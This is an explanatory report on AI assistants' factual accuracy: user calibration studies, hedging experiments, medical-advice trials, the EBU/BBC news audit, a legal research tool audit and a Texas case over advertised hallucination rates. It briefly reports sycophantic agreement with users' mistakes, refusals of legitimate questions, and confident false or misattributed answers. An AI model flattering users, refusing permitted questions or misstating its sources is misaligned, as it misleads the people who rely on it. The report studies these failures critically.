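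Asking users to rate an answer works badly when they discover a mistake only after the rating, as with the 30 April deadline, or never discover it. Someone who asks for medical advice, for example, may never learn that it was wrong. The results on sycophancy also show that a model can win approval by agreeing with a user's mistake that an accurate answer would correct. Asking users again after they have acted on an answer would help only if they have found out what went wrong.

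Supporters of satisfaction scores can fairly argue that a correct answer to the wrong question is also a failure. The clinician with the bleeding patient needed to call for help, and a list of true facts about haemophilia would not have been enough. An accuracy test that passed such a list would be as misleading as a five-star rating for an answer that gave a false deadline.

Separate scores for truth and satisfaction reveal both failures, provided that testers score the same answers on both. Suppose two assistants each give 100 answers, of which 80 are true and 80 satisfy the user:

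| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| True and satisfying | 80 | 60 |
| True but unsatisfying | 0 | 20 |
| False but satisfying | 0 | 20 |
| False and unsatisfying | 20 | 0 |

Assistant A's users are satisfied by exactly the answers that are true. Assistant B's users are satisfied by every false answer and complain only about true ones. If B's developer trained it further on only the satisfying answers, a quarter of the examples would be false. Training on only the true answers would avoid this, but a quarter of those would fail to satisfy the user. Only the 60 answers that are both true and satisfying are good training examples.

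## Experiments on what users expect AI systems to get right

A false answer does less harm when the user suspects it. A customer who doubts the shop assistant's answer, 30 April, will check the returns policy, but one who expects the assistant to be reliable about dates won't. Researchers have therefore compared what people expect language models to get right with what the models do get right.

### Turning expectations into numbers

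Researchers commonly ask people to estimate the chance that an answer is correct. The average of these estimates is the predicted accuracy, and the simplest comparison subtracts the model's actual accuracy from it. A finer measure, the expected calibration error, groups answers with similar estimates, finds the gap between predicted and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the sizes of the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

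The area under the curve (AUC) separately measures how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that people gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

Suppose the shop tests two assistants on the same 100 questions, and customers have the same expectations of both:

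| Questions | Customers' prediction | Assistant A correct | Assistant B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 simple | 90% | 72 (90%) | 64 (80%) |
| 20 complicated | 40% | 8 (40%) | 16 (80%) |
| All 100 | 80% | 80 | 80 |

Overall, customers predict 80% for each assistant, and each gets 80% right. But A fails where customers expect it to, and B doesn't. For B, the predictions are 10 points too high on simple questions and 40 points too low on complicated ones, so the calibration error is

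0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 16 points.

For A it is zero. The AUC is 0.75 for A and 0.5 for B, so customers' expectations of B are no better than guesses. If they trust the assistant with simple questions and phone the shop about complicated ones, A gives them 8 wrong answers and B gives them 16. With B they also make 16 unnecessary phone calls.

*The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) points out that when a model is right half the time, calibration error alone can't distinguish ratings that identify every mistake from a constant rating of 50%. Researchers therefore need both measures.

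### What readers infer from an explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, an internal probability that users don't normally see. They showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right.

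| Model and questions | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of people's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but their explanations gave readers little sense of which answers were likely to be right. People also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. Those who thought they knew a subject well were no better than others at judging answers about it.

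Longer explanations made people more confident in the models' answers but no better at judging whether those answers were correct. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words, and its short ones 34. A third version contained only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". Across the three models, the AUC, which measures how well people's confidence distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with that single sentence.

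Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only the ratings from cases where a participant had happened to see "not sure" with a low-confidence answer, "somewhat sure" with a medium one or "sure" with a high one. These ratings were closer to the truth and distinguished right answers from wrong ones better. But participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't supply the right one, and they couldn't look it up as they could have outside the experiment.

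Telling a model to sound unsure can also make its explanation worse. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts stuck together after a collision have the same velocity, but in the "not sure" version it added that they might be moving in different directions.

A model's internal confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough to remove most errors without also losing many valid answers. In an illustration in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), a model with well-calibrated confidence has to discard more than half of its valid answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%.

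The choice of questions partly explains how much participants overestimated the models' accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues selected questions across a range of model confidence levels, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Participants who expected the accuracy they were used to would have looked overconfident in the models. The choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were so poor at telling which answers were wrong.

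### What people infer from a single answer

Users also form expectations before they see an answer, often from how the model handled something else. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked participants to estimate the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, showed them the model's answer to a different question, and let them revise the estimate. The survey produced 18,972 pairs of before-and-after estimates on 79 tasks, from law to logic puzzles.

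For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds. When they did, the changes followed patterns that BERT, a small language model, could learn to predict. BERT predicted that a wrong answer was more likely to change someone's estimate than a right one (46% against 32%).

Vafa and colleagues use two imaginary models to show why such inferences matter. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Users of the first model see that it can only do arithmetic and ask it nothing else, so every answer they get is right. Users of the second conclude that it is good at mathematics and ask it all three kinds of question. If they ask the same number of each, a third of the answers are wrong, although the second model can do everything the first can and more. They also get twice as many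 right answers as users of the first, so the second model is worse for them only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

To test real models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's beliefs matched each model's performance. If *b* is the believed chance of a correct answer, and *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score before scaling is

*y* × *b* + *α* × (1 − *y*) × (1 − *b*).

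The weight *α* sets how much a wrong answer matters. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when *b* is at least *α* / (1 + *α*), a threshold of 50% when *α* is 1 and 99% when *α* is 99.

The comparison covered Alpaca, Mistral, StripedHyena, three sizes of Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. At 99% it had the worst, 0.379, while Alpaca, one of the smallest models, had the best, 0.392. GPT-4's right answers apparently led people to expect success on questions it then got wrong. But the difference at 99% is small, and the beliefs in this comparison are BERT's estimates of what people would think after seeing each model's answers. The result is a good reason to test strong models for this problem, but it doesn't prove that weaker models are safer.

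Later experiments support the idea that people generalise badly, but don't repeat the comparison between weak and strong models. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), researchers told users which kinds of question models tend to get right or wrong. Before the lesson, users predicted failure on 16 questions about moral scenarios. Afterwards they predicted failure on only three, probably because they had learned that models do well on sociology and thought the moral questions were part of it.

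A model's explanations of its answers may not help users much either. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Seeing its explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

An older experiment, reported in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), suggests a reason. Participants expected an AI system's different abilities to be correlated, and they continued to expect this after seeing evidence to the contrary.

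### Whether errors fall where people expect difficulty

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, found that models made more mistakes on hard questions than on easy ones, but still made mistakes on easy questions, where many people would expect almost none. They tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023: ten from OpenAI's GPT family (up to GPT-4), ten of Meta's LLaMA models and twelve versions of the open model BLOOM. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical jobs such as rearranging a schedule.

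Participants rated each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, the percentage of failures they expected from an average person. Unscrambling "efe" scored 18, and a 16-letter anagram scored 97. The models' accuracy fell as expected difficulty rose, but nearly all still made mistakes on easy questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest questions of any task. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly at medium and high difficulty, except in science, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

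The newer models also declined to answer less often. Zhou and colleagues found that as models grew, wrong answers made up a larger share of all wrong or avoided answers. This measure is close to the "hallucination rate" that Artificial Analysis uses. Models didn't become much more likely to decline as questions got harder, so users couldn't take an answer as a sign that the question was within the model's abilities.

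In a second experiment, people judged whether the models' answers were right. They rarely accepted wrong answers to easy additions and to many of the anagrams, which anyone can check by comparing the letters. On the other tasks, they accepted so many wrong answers that there was no level of difficulty at which people could be relied on to catch the errors.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures by o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models from 2024, but examples don't show how common the failures are. Larger tests since then support the link between human and model difficulty:

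- In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), people got 82.5% right on the puzzles that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved, and 47.8% on those it failed.
- *SciPredict* (2026) had models predict the results of scientific experiments. Human ratings of difficulty were a better guide to their accuracy than the models' own confidence.
- *The Shared Word* (2026) found the same general pattern in Dutch word puzzles. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgements had got wrong.

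There is less evidence on easy questions. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models doing word puzzles missed words such as "data" and "papa" more than 92% of the time, although people found these words easy. Models process text in chunks rather than single letters, so spelling may be an unusually bad case. Zhou and colleagues left out models that use tools or extended reasoning, and an assistant with a calculator should have little trouble with addition. Their finding that GPT-4 and its predecessors had almost no safe range therefore may not apply to the assistants of 2026.

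### Hedged answers and warnings

An assistant can warn users who can't predict its mistakes. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Some participants saw answers from a search assistant that got four of the eight right. For two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but..."). Everyone could also search the internet.

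| Group | Agreed with the assistant | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| General hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No assistant | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The 58.4% in the last row is how often people without the assistant happened to reach the same answer as the assistant. First-person hedges made users more accurate and less inclined to agree with the assistant. General hedges had smaller effects that could have been due to chance. First-person hedges also made people less eager to use the assistant again, so a company that chose the wording by that measure would have picked a version that left users less accurate.

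People without an assistant did best, because they used their own internet search for 93% of their answers, compared with 19% in the group whose assistant gave unhedged answers. When the assistant was wrong, its users answered 33% of questions correctly, compared with 65% for people without it. When it was right, its users answered 88.5% correctly, compared with 78% for people without it.

Kim and colleagues assigned the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The hedges helped by making people more cautious in general, which pays off when half the answers are false. It would pay off less with a better assistant. Within the first-person group, a hedge raised accuracy by 8.4 points when the assistant was wrong and lowered it by 3 points when it was right. If the assistant is right with probability *p*, the net effect is

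8.4 × (1 − *p*) − 3 × *p*.

When an assistant hedges every answer, users gain an estimated 2.7 points if it is right 50% of the time, gain nothing if it is right about 74% of the time, and lose 2.4 points if it is right 95% of the time. These estimates are rough, and people might react differently to an assistant that was usually right. But they show why it is better to hedge mainly on doubtful answers than on every answer.

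Small changes in how an answer is worded can have a large effect on how often people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% after "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". The published figures are all multiples of 4%, which suggests that each phrase was judged only about 25 times, so the gap between two similar phrases may be partly due to chance.

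Links to sources seem to help in a more targeted way than hedges do. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that clickable sources made people rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones. Explanations made people rely more on both, although they relied less on incorrect ones when the explanation contradicted itself.

### Medical advice for the public

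In the experiments so far, the researchers wrote the questions, but Bean and colleagues had members of the public talk to the models themselves, in a randomised study with 1,298 people. Given the medical scenarios directly, the models identified the correct condition in 94.9% of them. People using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5% of cases (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, 2026). The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, according to *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), and their users did no better than a control group without AI.

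A test of the models alone would therefore have overestimated their users' success rate by about 60 percentage points. Some of that gap may come from misplaced trust, but users also have to mention the right symptoms and recognise the right condition in the reply.

Hua and colleagues looked at the first of these steps with newer models. They wrote four scripts in which a patient begins vaguely and reveals the danger later. One opens with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". That patient turns out to have diabetes and have skipped an insulin injection, which can be life-threatening. In July 2026 they ran the scripts on models that stand in for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In 9 of 12 conversations, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any question. None of the three models began by asking the vomiting patient about long-term illnesses or medicines.

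A short instruction to ask questions first reduced the number of these conversations from 9 to none. Even then, only one model asked the vomiting patient about illnesses or medicines in its first reply. Once the patient mentioned a dangerous plan, the models corrected it in 8 of 9 cases without the instruction and in all 9 with it.

This study is not a repeat of Bean and colleagues'. It had no real patients, and its scripts were designed to invite the mistake. It shows that models from 2026 can still miss what a patient leaves out, but it doesn't measure how often real people would now reach the right diagnosis. Everyday language alone doesn't seem to be the obstacle. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), five recent models judged the urgency of cases correctly 70.1% of the time when questions were written in a patient's style and 63.6%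 of the time when they were written in an exam style.

Models are also poor at predicting what people want but haven't said. In *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, models predicted the expectations that users expressed. The best model covered only about 40% of them, even with far more guesses than the average user had expectations. Models predicted expectations about layout and presentation better than those about practical use or compliance with rules.

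### Who takes part and what they are asked to do

The benefit of an assistant depends heavily on who uses it. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a randomised trial with 68 students, and *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 doctors:

| Participants | Measure | Without a model | With a model |
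|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | Correct main diagnosis | 32.4% | 77.5% |
| Doctors | Diagnostic reasoning score | 74% | 76% |

The students gained most on a rare disease of the blood vessels, which 85% of the students with a model identified, compared with none of those without one. They knew enough medicine to describe the case to the model but too little to solve it alone. The doctors gained almost nothing, although the model on its own scored 16 points higher than the doctors who didn't use it. A hospital therefore can't predict its staff's results from a trial with students, or its patients' results from a trial with either group.

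The experiments on trust mostly used paid online workers in the United States. Kim and colleagues excluded 252 of 656 completed responses under their quality rules. They also warn that people may behave differently when the symptoms are their own. Someone with chest pain has more reason to check an answer than someone paid $5 for eight questions, but may be too frightened or too ill to check it.

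People's behavior can also differ from what they say they expect. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% did when they had the chance. More than 21% used it to work out which day comes two days after Monday. A survey that only asked people when they would rely on AI would have missed most of this use.

Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that expectations also change with experience. Participants in 2023 had known chatbots for less than a year, while many users now have several years of practice with much better models. These users may have learned which answers to doubt, or they may have stopped checking because they rarely see the assistant make a mistake. We can't tell which from old measurements of trust, so a company that replaces its model should measure its users' predictions again along with the model's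 accuracy.

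## Audits of AI answers in real use

Auditors test the same product customers use by asking it the kinds of questions customers ask, and people who know the subject grade the answers. In two of the largest audits, one of news answers and one of legal research tools, the graders judged whether an answer was true separately from whether its sources supported it.

### News answers graded by journalists

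*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU and BBC, 2025) reports a test organised by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity.

The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The organisers favoured questions that many of the broadcasters had covered, regardless of difficulty. Each prompt began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", because the broadcasters wanted to see how the assistants treated their journalism. Broadcasters that normally block AI assistants from their websites let them in for the test, so the assistants had better access to reliable news than usual.

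The 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They checked accuracy, quotations, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added its own opinions. On each criterion, they marked the answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. They judged inaccuracies by the facts on the day of the answer and counted one as significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

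The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. That figure combines very different faults, which the published counts make it possible to separate:

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Facts | Sourcing | Context | Opinion presented as fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 20% | 24% | 10% | 8% |
| Copilot | 37% | 18% | 15% | 23% | 6% |
| Gemini | 76% | 14% | 72% | 13% | 6% |
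| Perplexity | 30% | 16% | 15% | 10% | 6% |
| All four | 45% | 17% | 31% | 14% | 6% |

The "Facts" column leaves out misquotations. Including them raises the overall figure for accuracy problems from 17% to 20%, and the four assistants are then almost level, at 18% to 22%.

Gemini had by far the worst overall result because of its poor sourcing, although it made the fewest significant factual errors. It gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers, and in 54% it made a claim about its sources that was wrong or impossible to check. No other assistant made such claims in more than 4% of its answers. When Canada's CBC asked how the Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini credited several points to CBC News, but none of the five sources it listed were from CBC.

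The EBU and BBC suspect that the opening request caused some of this, because Gemini responded to it by naming the broadcaster without finding the broadcaster's articles. Few people begin a question that way, so the 72% figure may overstate what ordinary users see.

### What the mistakes looked like

Many of the factual errors came from outdated information. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one broadcaster that Francis was the Pope, although he had died in April. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. It also told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing an article from 2006.

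Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had a significant problem with them. The rate ranged from 4% for Copilot to 20% for Gemini. Perplexity, for example, changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" and kept the quotation marks. The change matters little to someone who only wants the gist, but a student who copies the line into an essay would be misquoting her.

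Other answers were wrong about who held an opinion. Copilot took a Czech politician's praise of NATO from an interview and stated it as fact. Gemini told the Swedish broadcaster SVT that SVT itself was among the critics of Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, when SVT had only reported their criticism.

Gemini also rejected a valid question about why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. It replied that they hadn't been and that the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station after their spacecraft malfunctioned. The reply is both a factual error and an expectation mismatch, because it is false and leaves the user without an explanation.

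The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC test. In a companion guide, the EBU and BBC list refusing a legitimate news question as a fault, along with sycophancy and an over-confident tone. To avoid these faults, an assistant therefore has to tell users when nobody yet knows the answer, which is harder than refusing or guessing.

### How strict the journalists were

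The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% between broadcasters. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this range. Each broadcaster graded about 120 answers, so if the true rate were 45% everywhere, nearly all of them would have reported between 36% and 54%. Assistants may do worse in some languages, or find fewer good sources in them. Some newsrooms may also have graded more strictly than others. The EBU and BBC briefed all the journalists with the same examples but still think differences in grading contributed. Because each broadcaster graded its own set of answers, it isn't possible to tell from the results how much these differences mattered.

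Project teams checked every significant issue for evidence. That removes false alarms, but it is unlikely to catch errors that the first journalist missed.

The broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome, because they worry that assistants draw readers away from their sites. The EBU (2025) is pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity. Hiding the assistants' names kept journalists from favouring one company over another, but they could still have graded all four too harshly. Outsiders can check their specific examples, though, and some errors, such as naming a dead man as the current Pope, don't depend on the grader's judgment.

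### Whether the assistants have improved

Only the BBC has graded the same assistants twice. Its journalists found significant issues in 51% of 362 answers from December 2024 and 37% of 237 answers in the 2025 study. This drop of 14 percentage points is too large to attribute to chance. The share of answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, but that drop could be due to chance because its margin of error is about seven points.

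The rounds also used different versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, paid in the first and free in the second, which may have made the second round harder. But the second round may have been easier in another respect, because its organisers had to fix their questions further in advance and so asked fewer about developing stories, which are difficult for assistants.

When the study came out in October 2025, the free version of ChatGPT had already moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The EBU said then that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no full repeat seems to have appeared. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 figures.

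Two other tests from 2026 give a more favourable picture, though neither measures the same thing. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims. They wrote queries based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. The good result for chatbots therefore doesn't apply to these summaries, which many people see without asking for them. The EBU and BBC had left out Google's summaries because Google often didn't show one for their questions.

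In the other test, reported in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. They graded the answers to 22 of the questions by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political subjects. Many of the answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But models sometimes presented old figures or policies as current, and several presented rules for one part of the UK as if they applied to all of it.

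Asking the same questions every day reveals changes in the answers. The EBU and BBC could not have seen such changes because their broadcasters asked each assistant each question once. But repeating questions doesn't replace asking new ones, and 22 questions are too few to estimate how often a chatbot fails.

### Legal research tools

Lawyers pay for AI tools that search a database of cases before answering, partly because the sellers have promised that this avoids invented cases. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three of these tools: LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI, and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. For comparison, they also tested GPT-4 without access to a database.

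The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that nobody could accuse them of keeping only the questions the tools failed. Eighty were general questions of law, some from practice bar exams. Another 70 had answers that depended on the date or the court, 30 asked for simple facts about a case, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers ran the tests between March and May 2024.

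People with legal training graded each answer in two steps. The first was correctness. Any false statement made an answer incorrect, but a true answer that covered only part of the question still counted as correct. The second step, for correct answers only, was whether the cited sources supported the main points. Suppose a lawyer asks whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage:

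| Answer | Grade |
|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established it | Accurate |
| Yes, with no source | Incomplete |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning | Hallucinated |
| No | Hallucinated |
| "I cannot answer that question" | Incomplete |

An answer counts as "hallucinated" here if it is false or wrongly claims that a source supports it. This is stricter than the usual test of faithfulness, because a tool that accurately summarises an overturned case also fails. A fourth reviewer regraded 48 of the answers using only the written instructions and agreed with the original grade on 85% of them.

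| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | over 1 in 6 |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). The databases reduced hallucinations but did not eliminate them. Ask Practical Law AI looks about as safe as Lexis+ AI in the last column only because it so often failed to give a usable answer. Excluding incomplete answers, about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's answers were hallucinated, as were nearly half of those from each of the other two.

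Westlaw's tool also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. This gave it more chances to make a mistake, and one mistake was enough to fail an answer. Magesh and colleagues found that faulty reasoning, often about documents that seemed relevant, also contributed to 61% of the Westlaw tool's hallucinations. One answer described a Supreme Court ruling as the opposite of what the court had decided. For Lexis+ AI, the most common cause was a poor search, which contributed to 47% of its hallucinations.

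A real link can make such errors harder to spot. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited a real case, but in that case the state's supreme court had struck the law down. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations". That claim is true if it means only that the cases exist, but a lawyer would reasonably expect it to mean that the cases support the answer.

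### The company's own figure

The first version of the study, in May 2024, covered Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's main research tool. Thomson Reuters objected, and the Stanford researchers replied that the company had turned down several requests for access, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). Thomson Reuters then gave them access, and they added the tool.

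When those results were worse, the company published its own figure. Mike Dahn, who led product management for Westlaw, wrote that internal testing showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024).

The 90% and 41% figures may conflict less than they seem to. Magesh and colleagues count incomplete answers as failures. If Thomson Reuters counted only false or wrongly sourced answers as failures, the comparable figure from the audit would be 67%. The remaining 23-point gap could come from easier questions or more lenient grading by the company. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions, and they acknowledge that their rates do not estimate how often lawyers in general receive a hallucinated answer. Outsiders cannot check these explanations without the company's questions, answers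 and grading rules.

A figure like Dahn's should still be based on a sample of real customer questions, and only the provider has those questions. The provider could draw the sample at random, remove identifying details, and let outsiders grade the answers. The EBU and BBC want AI developers to publish regular results by language and market, which would require a similar process.

The other objection is that the study is out of date. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the study appears to have tested older versions of the products. That is fair, and newer models have generally made fewer such errors. The study remains good evidence that a citation to a real case doesn't make an answer right, but a law firm shouldn't use its percentages to choose a tool in 2026.

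### Why audits and benchmarks give different numbers

Journalists found significant factual problems in 17% of AI answers about the news. On the benchmark AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.2 answers about 12% of questions wrongly. These figures can't be compared directly because they were produced in almost entirely different ways.

The benchmark's questions were chosen because they are hard for models, while the news questions were ones people had actually typed. The benchmark also tests memory, whereas the news assistants could search the web. Search should have made "Who is the Pope?" easy, but it also led to old pages, such as the 2006 article on bird flu. Finally, benchmark results usually come from companies' best models on generous settings, and the broadcasters tested the free versions.

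Strictness makes as much difference as any of these. The journalists rated 17% of answers as having significant factual problems and another 31% as having minor ones, so the failure rate is 17% or 48%, depending on whether minor problems count.

Accuracy scores also depend on whether a test grades single claims or whole answers. In both audits, as on FACTS Grounding, one serious error fails a whole answer. If a news answer makes 15 claims and errors are independent, an error in about 1.2% of claims is enough to fail 17% of answers. The same assistant could score nearly 99% on a benchmark that grades each claim, but would score 83% in an audit that grades whole answers. The lower figure is more useful to someone who reads the whole answer and acts on it.

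### Errors that people meet and harm that follows

None of these audits shows how often an ordinary user receives a wrong answer, because the auditors chose how many times to ask each question. In the EBU and BBC study, the share of answers with significant issues other than sourcing ranged from 9% for a question about how many countries would host matches in the 2026 World Cup to 48% for one about whether Trump was starting a trade war. If 80% of users' questions were like the first and 20% were like the second, about 17% of answers would have such an issue. With the proportions reversed, the figure would be about 40%, even though the assistants would be no less accurate on either type of question.

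The audits also lack a human baseline. Nobody gave the journalists ordinary news articles to grade on the same scale, or asked lawyers to answer the 202 questions with a traditional keyword search. The EBU and BBC accept that all news organisations sometimes make such errors, but point out that newsrooms have procedures for correcting them. The NPR and NewsGuard test is more helpful because it compared chatbots with the search engines people would otherwise have used.

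Harm is even harder to measure. The journalists judged whether an answer could mislead a reader, not whether it did. Two findings suggest that many errors go unnoticed. In a BBC survey published alongside the 2025 study, just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links. But an unnoticed error may have no consequences if the reader was only curious.

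Errors that receive the same grade can also have very different consequences. Gemini told the BBC that buying disposable vapes would become illegal in Britain, when the law would ban only their sale and supply. Someone who believed this might give up vapes a little early. Perplexity told Czech Radio that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, when the law doesn't regulate it at all, and that mistake might lead a couple to give up on having a child.

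## Regulatory and court cases about accuracy claims

When a wrong answer costs someone money or damages their reputation, a court or regulator may have to decide what people were entitled to expect from the AI system. The decisions so far depend mostly on what the company promised, what it warned users about and whether the user had reason to doubt the answer. They don't set a maximum error rate. Most of the cases were settled, came from lower courts or are still in progress, so they are weak precedents.

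### The hallucination rate that Pieces advertised

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that reads hospital patients' records and summarizes their condition and treatment for staff. In August 2023, the company announced that it had produced more than a million summaries with a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.1%, and said it guaranteed its low rate by contract (Pieces Technologies, 2023). In the advertising that Texas later investigated, it claimed a lower severe hallucination rate, less than 1 in 100,000, and a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

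Those last two figures are the same number, so they don't help a hospital understand how "critical" differs from "severe". The 2023 announcement also printed the rate as "<.001" in one place. That equals 0.1%, but a reader who assumed that a percent sign was missing would get a rate 100 times lower. By September 2024 the company had produced about 5.4 million summaries, so the differences matter:

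| Claim | Severe hallucinations | In 5.4 million summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement, August 2023 | Under 1 in 1,000 | Under 5,400 |
| Advertising that Texas investigated | Under 1 in 100,000 | Under 54 |
| Chief executive's target, August 2023 | Under 1 in 1,000,000 | About 5 at most |

A company spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the system picked summaries at random, a second AI compared them with the medical records and flagged any that might contain a severe hallucination, and a physician then reviewed and corrected the flagged summaries.

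With this method, physicians never see an error that the second AI misses. If it misses half of the severe hallucinations, a measured rate of 1 in 100,000 means a real rate of 2 in 100,000. Misses on that scale are realistic, since the graders used on FACTS Grounding accepted between a third and a half of the unsupported answers in a 2025 test. It is also unclear from the spokesperson's description whether the rate counts errors before or after physicians corrected them.

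The company had an obvious reason to use AI for the first check, because relying on physicians alone would take many hours. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, physicians would have to read about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe hallucinations. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take only about 3,000 summaries, or 250 hours.

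### What Texas alleged and what the settlement required

Texas investigated under its law against deceptive trade practices. In a September 2024 press release, the state Attorney General's Office said the metrics were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the products' accuracy and safety. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the products. The press release did not include an error rate calculated by the state.

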